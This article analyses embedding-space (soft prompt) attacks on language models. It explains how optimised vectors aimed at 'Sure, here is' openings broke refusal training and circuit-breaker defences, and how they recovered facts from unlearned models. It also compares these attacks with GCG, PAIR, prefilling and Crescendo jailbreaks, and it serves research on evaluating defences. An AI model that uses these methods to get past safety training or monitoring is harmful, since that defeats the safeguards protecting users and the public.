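# Embedding-space attacks on language models and the behaviour that word prompts do not reach

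## Word prompts, vector prompts and three meanings of "unreachable"

An embedding-space attack makes a language model produce a chosen output by changing the numbers the model computes with, instead of the words a user types. A language model first converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can skip that step and feed in vectors directly, including ones that match no word. Since 2023, researchers have used this to get harmful answers from chat models that normally refuse, and to recover facts that further training was supposed to have removed, often where the word prompts they also tried had mostly failed. Whether this shows that vectors can reach behaviour that words cannot depends on what "cannot" means, and people use it for at least three different claims.

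### From text to vectors

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. The model has an embedding table with one row of numbers per token, and it looks up the row for each token in the input. That row is a vector called the token's embedding, so an input of n tokens becomes n vectors. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists an embedding length of 1,600 for GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 16,384 for the largest Llama 3. The model adds information about each token's position, and its layers then compute from the vectors without going back to the tokens.

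The model outputs an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the input is "a" and the most likely next token is "b", the next input is "a b".

Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same output. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses this when it treats prompting as a problem in control theory. Greedy decoding also makes it possible to call a string unreachable, because a prompt either produces that string or doesn't. A model that samples at random gives every string some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking any prompt can produce any string.

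### A finite set of points

A vocabulary of |V| tokens gives |V|ⁿ word prompts of length n. For 32,000 tokens and a length of 20, that is about 10⁹⁰ prompts, a finite number but too many to enumerate. Each prompt is a point in a continuous space with n × d dimensions, where d is the width of an embedding. The model can also do its arithmetic on any point between these prompts.

A soft prompt is a sequence of n vectors from anywhere in that space. The rows of the embedding table are among the available choices, so every word prompt of n tokens is also a soft prompt of n vectors. It follows, without any experiment, that soft prompts can do at least as much as word prompts of the same length. This argument doesn't establish whether a word prompt of 200 tokens can do more than a soft prompt of 20 vectors, or less.

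It also doesn't establish how much more the vectors can do at the same length, which is the open question. In principle the answer could be "nothing", since the extra inputs might all lead to outputs that some word prompt already gives. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states, almost surely produces states that no prompt produces. But the theorem concerns exact states, and two states that differ in the sixth decimal place will usually give the same next token. A state that no prompt produces is therefore weak evidence of an *output* that no prompt produces.

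Vector prompts and word prompts also differ in how an attacker can search for them. The output probabilities change smoothly as the numbers in a vector change, so an attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust each number to make the target text more likely. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so an attacker searching over word prompts has to swap tokens and test the results. When a vector prompt succeeds and a word prompt of the same length fails, vectors may be able to produce more outputs, or they may just be easier to search.

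### Three claims

Write M(x) for the model's greedy output on prompt x, with any fixed request or system message held constant, and suppose that a soft prompt of n vectors has produced some output y. "No discrete prompt reaches this behaviour" can then mean:

- (a) No word prompt of the same length produces it: M(x) ≠ y for every x of n tokens.
- (b) No word prompt of any practical length produces it: M(x) ≠ y for every x up to some generous limit, such as the longest input the model accepts.
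- (c) No search has found one.

For a looser behaviour, such as "complies with the request", y becomes a set of acceptable outputs and the definitions carry over.

The first two meanings can be stated formally using definitions from Bhargava and colleagues. They define the reachable set as all the outputs that some word prompt can steer the model to from a given starting text, and they also define a restricted version for prompts of at most k tokens. Claim (a) means that y is outside the restricted set for a small k, and claim (b) means the same for a large k, except that their set also admits shorter prompts. Claim (b) implies (a), but (a) does not imply (b). If either claim is true, a search at the lengths it covers will fail. A single working prompt at those lengths refutes the claim, but a failed search leaves both claims undecided.

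That asymmetry also applies to their experiments, which can only establish a lower bound on what is reachable. The bound was high. On Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, with passages from Wikipedia as starting text, prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens the model already rated most likely, the figure was at least 85%. Some of the tokens it rated *least* likely became the top choice with four prompt tokens or fewer. These results are for single tokens, and a whole paragraph of forbidden instructions is a much harder target. Still, a low probability under ordinary prompts is evidently a poor reason to call an output unreachable.

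Claims of type (c) also tend to go out of date. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes one case. Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that altered images could break models that take both pictures and text, while existing text attacks struggled. They conjectured that a better text optimiser might succeed. In the same year, Zou and colleagues published one, the greedy coordinate gradient method (GCG), which uses gradients at the embedding layer to shortlist token swaps, tests them and keeps the best. GCG's success showed that it would have been a mistake to read the earlier failures as (b).

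A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to tell (a) from (c). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares 20 searched word tokens at the end of a prompt with 20 soft tokens in the same place. Both were optimised towards the same internal state, which is associated with answering in German. The soft tokens produced German on 29 of 30 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, well above the word suffix. (Soft tokens can fail too: at double the steering strength, Qwen dropped to 21, largely because it returned empty outputs.) The paper attributes the gap to the limits of discrete search. That may well be right, but the results would look the same if no good 20-token suffix existed. Claim (b) is surely false here, since the word prompt "please answer in German" should work.

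### Making a model print a given string

The three claims are easiest to tell apart when the target is an arbitrary string. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for whether a model has memorised a text. They divide the length of the text by the length of the shortest word prompt that makes the model output it exactly, and count the text as memorised if the ratio is above one. To estimate the shortest prompt, they ran GCG from a random five-token start, trying one token fewer after each success and five more after each failure.

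As a check, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew 100 strings of random tokens, between 3 and 17 tokens long, and searched for prompts that would make models from the Pythia family print them. They never found a prompt shorter than the string. A gradient-free random search did slightly worse and led to the same conclusion. By itself this is claim (c), since, as they acknowledge, a search gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt unless it tries the astronomically large set of all prompts. But there are too few prompts shorter than a string to cover all strings of its length, so most random strings have no shorter prompt, and (a) is true for those strings and those lengths.

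Claim (b) fails because a prompt that says "repeat this" and then gives the string will work on any model that is good at repeating. This prompt is only a few tokens longer than the string, so a string that no ten-token prompt can elicit may be easy to elicit with twenty-five tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise the same prompt as an objection to an older definition, under which a text counts as memorised if any prompt elicits it. They also mention that a short prompt can produce a long output if the output follows a pattern, as when the few tokens of "count from 1 to 1000" yield thousands.

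The repeat prompt also shows that (b) needs an extra condition when the question is what a model knows, because a prompt that already contains the secret can't show whether the model knew it. Bhargava and colleagues set aside a similar trivial case, in which the input contains the desired output. Soft prompts may have the same problem, since an optimiser working towards a known target text may encode that text in the vectors.

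### The two kinds of training under attack

Most of the attacks target one of two things that developers do to a model after its main training. The first is refusal training. A pre-trained model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses, then usually train it further against a reward model, a second network that scores outputs as human raters would. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It makes "I can't help with that" a more likely opening than "Sure, here is" when a harmful request is worded like those in training. It doesn't necessarily remove what the model would need to write the harmful answer.

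Unlearning, a more ambitious goal, is further training meant to stop the model giving out chosen information, such as a copyrighted book, personal data or dangerous knowledge. One simple method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text to be forgotten less likely. It is hard to check that unlearning has worked. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to remove 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model reproduced none of the removed answers when asked the questions. However, optimised word prompts shorter than the answers still drew out a considerable share of them, while no such short prompts were found for random strings. They also examined a version of Llama 2 from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove Harry Potter. It answered correctly when asked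 in Russian, with no optimiser needed. The earlier claim that it had forgotten was of type (c) and rested on a very limited search.

### From cheap fine-tuning to an attack

Soft prompts began as a way to save storage. Fine-tuning requires keeping a full copy of a model's weights for each task, which is burdensome for GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and impractical for GPT-3, with 175 billion. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) froze the weights and trained only a short run of vectors placed in front of the input at every layer, around 250,000 numbers for the task of turning a data table into a sentence. They had first considered using words, but they judged optimisation over words too hard computationally, and in preliminary trials GPT-2 and BART failed to follow plain instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence".

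Li and Liang also ranked three kinds of prompt from least to most expressive: discrete prompts, free vectors at the input only ("embedding-only"), and vectors at every layer. They measured the difference between the last two. On a set of restaurant descriptions, prefix-tuning, which uses vectors at every layer, scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, against 62.2 for ten embedding-only vectors and 48.1 for one. They ranked embedding-only above discrete prompts by argument. A discrete prompt has to match the embeddings of real words, so free embeddings are an upper bound on it and "strictly more expressive". This containment argument does show that free embeddings can do no worse than discrete prompts. But it shows "strictly more" only for the set of inputs, and they report no optimised word prompt on the task that would show it for outputs.

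Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the trained vectors in deeper layers and kept only those at the input, the form that later attacks use. They describe prompt design as selecting entries from a table of frozen embeddings, whereas prompt tuning gives the prompt its own parameters. For the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. At that model size, the method matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. Their tuned prompts also beat GPT-3 with handwritten prompts by a lot, but because the models differ, this is weak evidence about the gap between soft prompts and word prompts.

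Nobody proposed using the technique against chat models for another two years. Schwinn and colleagues say this was because most research on attacks focused on closed models whose interfaces accept only text, and because vectors made for one model don't directly fit another. They pointed out that someone who wants malicious code or a stream of misinformation can download an open model instead.

The attack converts a harmful request into embedding vectors in the usual way, then adjusts those vectors to make an affirmative opening more likely, because a model that has begun with "Sure, here is" tends to continue. Each step changes every number in the chosen vectors by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The attack updates all the chosen positions at once, whereas GCG changes one token at a time, and it doesn't limit how far the vectors can move from their starting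 values. The final vectors don't match any words. The method worked on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model within a handful of steps, though the output sometimes ended up repeating one phrase.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) later tested directly whether vectors optimised on one model work on others. Soft prompts of 80 vectors were each optimised on one model and tried on others of the same width, so that the vectors had the right shape. Across eight models in three groups, they seemingly did not transfer, whereas word prompts found by GCG are known to. An embedding-space attack is therefore a direct threat only to a model whose weights the attacker holds. For a model that accepts only text, Mishra and colleagues warn against treating success with privileged access as proof of a weakness to prompts, and a soft prompt's success needs the same caution until someone finds words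 that have the same effect.

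## Breaking refusals in safety-trained chat models

The 2023 demonstration covered a single chat model. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on five, alongside four word-based attacks, and also tried it on unlearned models. Two of the five chat models had circuit breakers, a new defence that had withstood nearly every attack its inventors tried. The embedding-space attack got a harmful reply to every request on every model, while the word-based attacks got none on one of the defended models. Part of this gap comes from using vectors instead of words, and part from how the experimenters scored the replies.

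### The objective and the update

The attacker appends n extra vectors, written e_adv, to the embeddings e of the harmful request. (In the 2023 version, the attacker altered the request's own vectors.) The target text y is an affirmative opening that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is a guide on how to" followed by the topic. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and this text:

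L(e_adv) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | e, e_adv, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

It is low when the model gives each token of the opening a high probability after the ones before it. The update is the same signed step as in 2023, applied to the added vectors:

e_adv ← e_adv − α · sign(∇L)

Here α is the step size. The update uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient ∇L, so entries of 0.5 and −0.002 lead to changes of −α and +α. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, a version rescaled by the gradient's length, and a version with momentum, and found the signed update the most stable. The choice of update later became important in the argument about circuit breakers.

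As in 2023, the attack relies on a model's tendency to continue once it has begun to comply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested how often a compliant opening is enough by itself. They wrote the beginning of a compliant reply into the model's turn and let the model continue, with no optimisation. This attack, called prefilling, obtained harmful replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct on 95.0% of requests and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 84.9%.

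The opening of the reply is easy to write because the attacker doesn't need to know the answer. The optimiser is never given the harmful content, so it can't encode the answer in the vectors. Any detailed instructions in the reply therefore came from the model's weights.

When Schwinn and colleagues scored a reply, they had the model generate it after the request, the optimised vectors and the target text, so the model didn't have to produce the affirmative opening itself. On an ordinary model, prefilling that opening in plain words might have produced most of the effect without any optimised vectors. But prefilling poorly explains the results on the circuit-breaker models, because on its own it worked on only 4.9% of requests to the defended Mistral and 3.3% to the defended Llama 3.

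### Circuit breakers and their first evaluation

Refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. Circuit breakers are meant to act later, on the model's internal states while it writes harmful text. Zou and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful replies without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals don't interfere. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals that the model should keep.

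Write h(x) for the original model's internal state on a text x and h′(x) for the copy's state on the same text. The two losses are:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)));
- on text to retain, ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖, the distance between the two states.

The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore turns the copy's states away from the original ones until they are at right angles, and then stops. The second loss keeps all other states where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. If the training works, a model that starts on a harmful answer reaches states that are useless for continuing it, and the text becomes incoherent. With a prefilled harmful opening, the defended Llama 3's states at layer 10 and beyond diverged sharply from the original model's before it had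 generated any tokens.

Zou and colleagues argue that the states a model needs to write harmful text don't depend on the attack that led to them, so the defence should work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. They describe it as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, which is a much stronger claim than anyone can make for refusal training. If the ability is gone, no input can bring it out, so soft prompts should fail too.

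They tested the defence with an embedding-space attack, which they called an "unrealistically strong threat model". The defence appeared to work, as the attack's success rate fell from 92.1% on the ordinary Mistral model to 15.7% on the defended one, and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3.

In the same results, the word-based attack PAIR did better than the embedding attack against the defended Mistral, reaching 23.3%. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. Its higher score should have raised suspicion, because soft prompts include all word prompts of the same length, so a good optimiser over vectors shouldn't lose to a search over words. PAIR's prompts may have been longer than the soft prompt, but it is more likely that the optimiser was doing badly.

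A July 2024 re-evaluation that strengthened the attack supports that reading. The original attack used plain gradient descent, and its success depended heavily on the step size. Switching to signed updates and a different starting point raised the success rates from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3, without tuning or extra computation. Scoring several generations per attack instead of one then raised both rates to 100%.

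The rise to just over 50% comes from a better attack, and this is the fair figure to compare with the original ones. The further rise to 100% comes from a stricter standard for the defence. Someone who has the weights can generate as many replies as they like, so the cumulative figure is the right measure of whether the model can be made to comply, but comparing it with a word-based attack that had only one try would be unfair.

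Either way, the model could still produce the harmful answers, so "removing the ability" was too strong a description. A plausible explanation is that the training only changes the internal states that its examples produce. Zou and colleagues' own tests give some support to this. When they trained on a single category of harm, protection in the other categories depended on how similar they were to it, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less well than training on a broad one.

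Zou and colleagues had the chance to respond in the conference version of the circuit-breaker paper, but its main text still gives 15.7% and 9.6%. It also gives 7.9% for Cygnet, a more heavily defended version of Llama 3, under what appears to be the same embedding attack. The 7.9% figure is hard to interpret until someone repeats the test with a better optimiser. So are the low figures Zou and colleagues report for harmfulness probes, small classifiers that monitor the model's internal states and stop the reply when they detect harm. They do point out that nobody had optimised an attack against the probes.

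### The comparison with word-based attacks

Schwinn and colleagues took their requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests with a trained classifier for judging the replies. They compared the embedding attack with four word-based attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and one they call adaptive. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the adaptive attack relies on a template that a person builds for each model. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

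| Attack | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama 2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 65.5 | 61.0 | 7.5 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 89.5 | 93.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 89.5 | 87.5 | 34.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive templates | 100 | 100 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Embedding-space attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The embedding attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while the word-based attacks took about 210 to 2,200 seconds. The adaptive templates were the slowest, at roughly 2,000 seconds or more. Schwinn and colleagues allowed ten times as many steps on the circuit-breaker models, but the average time was barely longer, which suggests that timing stopped at the first success. They also ran the embedding attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and again reached 100% success.

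The last three columns are the ones that test the attack, because a 100% in the bottom row is less impressive for a model that already complies with some of these requests. According to *HarmBench*, Mistral complies with 46% of them when a user simply asks, Vicuna with 21.5%, and Llama 2 with none.

The rows also seem to use different scoring. For the embedding attack, Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply 20 times during the optimisation and counted a request as broken if any reply was harmful. The PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG figures for the three ordinary models are within half a percentage point of *HarmBench*'s published results, which is also the best evidence for which figures belong to which attack. The figures for the defended Mistral are identical to those of Zou and colleagues. So the word-based figures probably measure the success of one finished prompt per request, while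 the embedding attack had up to 20 chances.

Schwinn and colleagues report that repeated tries during the optimisation raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. These figures come from the first version of their paper, which included no circuit-breaker models and looked for refusal keywords instead of using a classifier.

Repeated tries also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. *HarmBench*'s classifier agrees with human labels 93.2% of the time. If it wrongly counted 3% of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes were independent, twenty tries would give at least one false success on 46% of requests. Mistakes on 20 similar replies surely aren't independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, and it can't account for the whole gap on the defended Llama 3. Still, "100%" here means only that the classifier counted at least one of 20 replies to each request as a success.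 Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the instructions in those replies were correct.

### One soft prompt for many requests

The universal version of the attack uses a single e_adv for all N requests in a training set, so the attacker minimises the average loss, (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(eᵢ ‖ e_adv), yᵢ). Here F is the model, eᵢ ‖ e_adv is the i-th request followed by the added vectors, and yᵢ is that request's affirmative opening. Schwinn and colleagues optimised e_adv on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It worked on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2, 97.5% for Mistral with circuit breakers and 96.25% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

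These are the most informative numbers in the paper. A soft prompt that works on requests outside its training set must do something general, such as putting the model into a state in which it complies, whereas one made for a single request might work through some accident specific to that request. The defended models resisted the attack slightly less well than Llama 2, but the comparison shows little because the base models differ and the attack had a larger budget against the defended models.

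Schwinn and colleagues compared the universal attack with fine-tuning, the usual way to strip refusals from an open model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. After 50 iterations, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the held-out requests. The soft prompt matched this after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20, with less memory and without any examples of harmful replies. The comparison somewhat favours the soft prompt, because its training requests came from the same benchmark as the test requests and the fine-tuning data did not. Still, the soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its success shows what the released model can already produce. This is harder to conclude from fine-tuning, which changes the weights and may produce harmful answers partly because of the harmful examples in the training data.

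Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether inputs that match no words produce nonsense, by measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. Perplexity fell under attack on every model, most of all on Mistral. This is only partial evidence of fluency, because a reply that repeats one phrase is also very predictable, and the 2023 attack sometimes produced such replies. Better evidence is that *HarmBench*'s classifier classified the replies as real attempts at the harmful task. Scores from a separate toxicity classifier rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna.

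### What the word-based failures establish

The hand-built templates also reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2. For the requests in this benchmark, that refutes claim (b), that no word prompt of practical length works, and claim (c), that no search has found one. The advantage of the vectors on these models is speed, since they take about a second of computing, while the templates take half an hour or more plus the labour of building them.

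Claim (a), about word prompts of the *same* length, remains open on Llama 2, because a template can be far longer than the soft prompt it is compared with. GCG is the closest to a same-length comparison, since it searches for a short suffix in the place where the soft prompt would go. It worked on 34.5% of requests. For the rest, the experiment doesn't show whether no working suffix exists or the search failed to find one. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack stopped working when they replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token, but this rules out only one of the vast number of suffixes of that length.

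The adaptive attack, the only word-based method that had succeeded everywhere else, could not be run on the circuit-breaker models because its inventors had published no template for them. The 23.3% and 0% are the best results of three other search procedures, and they can support at most claim (c).

Even the 0% is uncertain. Schwinn and colleagues report 0.0% for both PAIR and GCG on the defended Llama 3, but Zou and colleagues report 7.5% for PAIR and 2.5% for GCG in their own tests. Zou and colleagues also report 1.2% with no attack, so the bare request was sometimes enough. For those requests all three claims are false, at least for any soft prompt of the same length as the word prompt that worked.

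Meanwhile, others were finding better word-based attacks. The post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* describes one guided by the model's internal activations instead of by an affirmative opening. The post reports that this attack easily breaks the circuit-breaker model, even when the prompt must also read as fluent text. It dates from the summer of 2024, before the conference at which Schwinn and colleagues presented their work. Their statement that only embedding attacks got past circuit breakers was therefore accurate for the attacks they compared but already out of date in general. Claim (b) is false for each request that the fluent attack broke.

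The same post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, also tried ordinary word-based optimisation with a different target text, one that skips "Sure, here is" and goes straight to the first step of an answer. It called the defence "moderately" vulnerable to this. A commenter objected that the target was chosen and tested on the same single request. This is a fair complaint about the word "moderately", since one request can't support an estimate of how often the attack works. But for that request, changing the target did turn a failed search into a successful one, so a failure with one target text is weak evidence about other targets.

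The 2024 comparison also left out word prompts spread over a conversation. In a Crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, building on the model's own replies. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studies Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its circuit-breaker version. It examines how the models' internal states differ between a Crescendo conversation and a single-turn request, and how they change with the number of turns and the model's own answers. These differences are relevant to circuit breakers, which depend on harmful replies passing through recognisable states. If a gradual conversation leads to the same reply through different states, the training may not cover them.

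### Embedding attacks in 2026

The models in all of these experiments are from 2023 and 2024. A more recent paper, *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), tested a new embedding attack on four open-weight chat models. The new attack outperformed a version of GCG, a word-based beam search, and the attack by Schwinn and colleagues on both benchmarks.

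Li and colleagues make small changes to the embeddings of the request itself, without appending anything. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this in 2024 because they expected it to overfit and degrade the text, but Li and colleagues found that the replies stayed on topic for the large majority of prompts. When they replaced each altered vector with its nearest token, they recovered the original request exactly on all four models.

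Li and colleagues used a stricter test than the 2024 experiments. The model had to give the requested harmful information when generating freely, and a language model judged the whole reply, because checks for refusal keywords often count repetitive text or an empty outline as a success. Under this scoring, the new attack did about equally well on all four models. Results for the three older attacks varied much more, including for the one that had scored 100% on every model in 2024. That uniform score was evidently due partly to the cumulative scoring and the supplied opening.

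None of this supports claim (b), because the word-based attacks in the comparison are again searches with a fixed budget. But the 2026 result does show that a successful soft prompt may reveal little about which words would work, since the closest word prompt to each of these soft prompts is the plain harmful request, which safety training teaches models to refuse.

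## Recovering answers from models trained to forget

Unlearning is supposed to remove information, so an attack on an unlearned model has to get a correct answer, not just a compliant one. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack recovered many of the missing answers from two kinds of unlearned model. But on one test bed, asking the ordinary question a hundred times recovered nearly as many, and on the other it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from recovered facts.

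### Harry Potter and the invented authors

One test bed is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget Harry Potter (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023). Asked who Harry Potter is, the original model describes the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels, while the retrained model describes a British actor, writer and director. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword.

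Comparable language models that were not trained on text about Harry Potter are hard to find. *TOFU* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, avoids this problem by using invented facts. Its questions about fictitious authors, written by GPT-4, are the ones Schwarzschild and colleagues used in their memorisation test. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. They can also fine-tune a second model on everything except those authors, which shows how a model behaves without training on those facts.

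Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on TOFU and then trained it to forget 1% of the authors in the dataset. This is a small test, since the 1% set has only 40 questions, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). For unlearning, they tried gradient ascent and gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the facts the model should keep.

### A target text without the answer

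The attack appends vectors to the question and optimises them with the same signed updates as before. The target text for every TOFU question is "Sure, the answer is". GPT-4 wrote an affirmative opening for each Harry Potter question, and Schwinn and colleagues checked by hand that none of these openings revealed the answer.

As in the refusal experiments, the optimiser can't encode an answer in the vectors if it isn't given one, so a correct reply has to come from the model's weights or from a guess.

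The scoring does add a little information about the answer. The success rate is again cumulative, so one correct reply among many is enough. Picking the correct reply out of 100 requires knowing the answer, and the choice supplies up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A model that merely produces 100 different guesses can therefore look knowledgeable if one of them is right. This could matter a lot for a question with few plausible answers, such as the profession of an author's father, but it matters little for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, which nobody would guess by chance.

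### How many answers came back

The original Llama 2 answered 19 of the 55 Harry Potter questions (34.5%). The unlearned model answered two (3.6%), but under the best universal attack it answered 17 (30.9%). The table gives the percentage answered in each configuration, including last-layer-only figures from the first version of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues.

| Attack | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
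|---|---|---|---|---|
| One soft prompt per question | all | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| One soft prompt per question | last only | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Universal | all | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| Universal | last only | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |

The "all" rows come from a variant that decodes a token from every layer at each step, in case an answer appears in an earlier layer but not in the output. Most of the correct answers still came from the last layer, and none came from the first 16 of the 32 layers.

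The replies were fairly convincing. Without the attack, the unlearned model said Harry's two best friends were Sarah and Tom and his sport was "Questing". Under attack, it answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and Quidditch. Other replies rambled. When asked about the three-headed dog, the model gave emoji as the dog's name in several of the books before giving Fluffy. This reply still counted as a success because the keyword could appear anywhere in the 100 generated tokens.

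The original model's score of 34.5% is suspiciously low. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, the original chat model immediately completes a sentence about Harry's best friends with the right names, and most of the 55 questions are similar. The test probably misses part of what the original model knows, so 34.5% is a poor estimate of how much there was to recover.

Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a universal soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. With this prompt, the model answered 12 of the 42 test questions (28.6%). This was the best of twelve configurations, and when they used half the questions for optimisation, the best result was 5 of 28 (17.9%). They take the 28.6% result as evidence that the attack transfers within a topic. That seems right, but the test sets are so small that a few answers could change the results substantially.

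For comparison, the researchers tried two older methods that look for the answer in the model's internal layers. The head projection attack passes the internal states through the model's output layer, which converts them into token probabilities, and takes the most likely tokens. It recovered answers to four questions (7.2%). The probability delta attack looks for the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, and it recovered answers to five (9.0%).

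The model may still have held much of the knowledge despite those low scores. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested the logit lens, the technique behind both methods, on models unlearned in a different way, by redirecting their internal states. The lens could no longer turn the altered states into the right words, but fine-tuning or pruning the same models often brought accuracy back close to the original level. The Harry Potter model may be different, but these results show that other methods can restore knowledge that the lens fails to find.

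### Why more vectors did worse

Twenty vectors recovered fewer answers than one in every row of the table, even though they give the optimiser more freedom. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss depends only on how likely the opening of the reply is, not on what follows. Twenty vectors in this model contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, far more than are needed to make a few words likely. The optimiser can push the vectors into a region where the model produces the opening almost regardless of the question, which makes the rest of the reply worse.

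Two observations support this. Larger changes to the vectors coincided with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers. The universal soft prompt, which has to work on many questions at once and so cannot be tailored as closely to any one of them, did better than the individual prompts in all six comparisons.

Optimising the attack further therefore doesn't necessarily give an auditor a better test. The attack can drive its loss almost to zero and still fail to produce a fact that the model retains. The share of answers it recovers, excluding lucky guesses, is a lower bound on the share the model retains.

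### A hundred tries at the ordinary question

Schwinn and colleagues describe 30.9% as close to the original model's 34.5%, but the attacked model had many tries at each question and the original model had only one. The main text gives the number of tries as 20, but according to the appendix, they scored the reply at all 100 iterations for unlearning. Decoding 32 layers at each iteration gives up to 3,200 token sequences per question.

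One baseline makes the comparison fairer by asking the unlearned model each plain question 100 times, with no added vectors. It samples each token from the ten most probable, at a temperature of 2, which gives the less probable ones more of a chance. At least one reply was correct on 27.8% of the questions.

This baseline reads only the last layer, so it should be compared with the universal attack read from the last layer, which reached 25.5%. The plain question did slightly better than the soft prompt, but its temperature was the best of five tried on the same questions. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the baseline reached 23.6%, or 13 questions to the attack's 14. Sampling requires only an interface that allows repeated questions, without gradients or access to the weights.

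Combining the attack with sampling gave 38.2%, which Schwinn and colleagues point out is more than the original model's 34.5%. This doesn't mean that the unlearned model knows more than the original, because the original would presumably also have scored well above 34.5% with a hundred samples per question.

The attack does produce a higher share of correct replies than sampling. In the first version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues report that an average of 9.7% of replies were correct once the attack had triggered the affirmative opening, compared with 3.6% for sampling. The attack is therefore the better choice for someone who can make only a few tries.

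The 3.6% rate of correct replies is also evidence against blind guessing. If that rate applied equally to every question, 100 independent tries would answer about 97% of them. Sampling answered only 27.8%, so the correct replies must have been concentrated on those questions, where roughly one reply in eight was right. Blind guessing at names from a fantasy series wouldn't produce that pattern. The model still had those facts, and training had mostly just stopped them from being its most likely replies.

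Claims (a) to (c) concern greedy output, so strictly they don't cover sampling. But sampling is relevant when testing whether the facts are gone, because asking the ordinary question in words and sampling the answers recovers most of what the soft prompts recovered.

Other word prompts seem to recover more. Besides the questions in Russian, Schwarzschild and colleagues found a short, garbled prompt, consisting of "Harry Potter quoted", a stray character and "brave theme", that made the model produce Dumbledore's line about choices and abilities. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) report in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the model revealed all the unlearned information once they reworded the prompts by hand and used the chat format. They noticed this in exploratory tests and give no success rate. If the result is correct, claim (b) is false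 for essentially every Harry Potter fact they tried.

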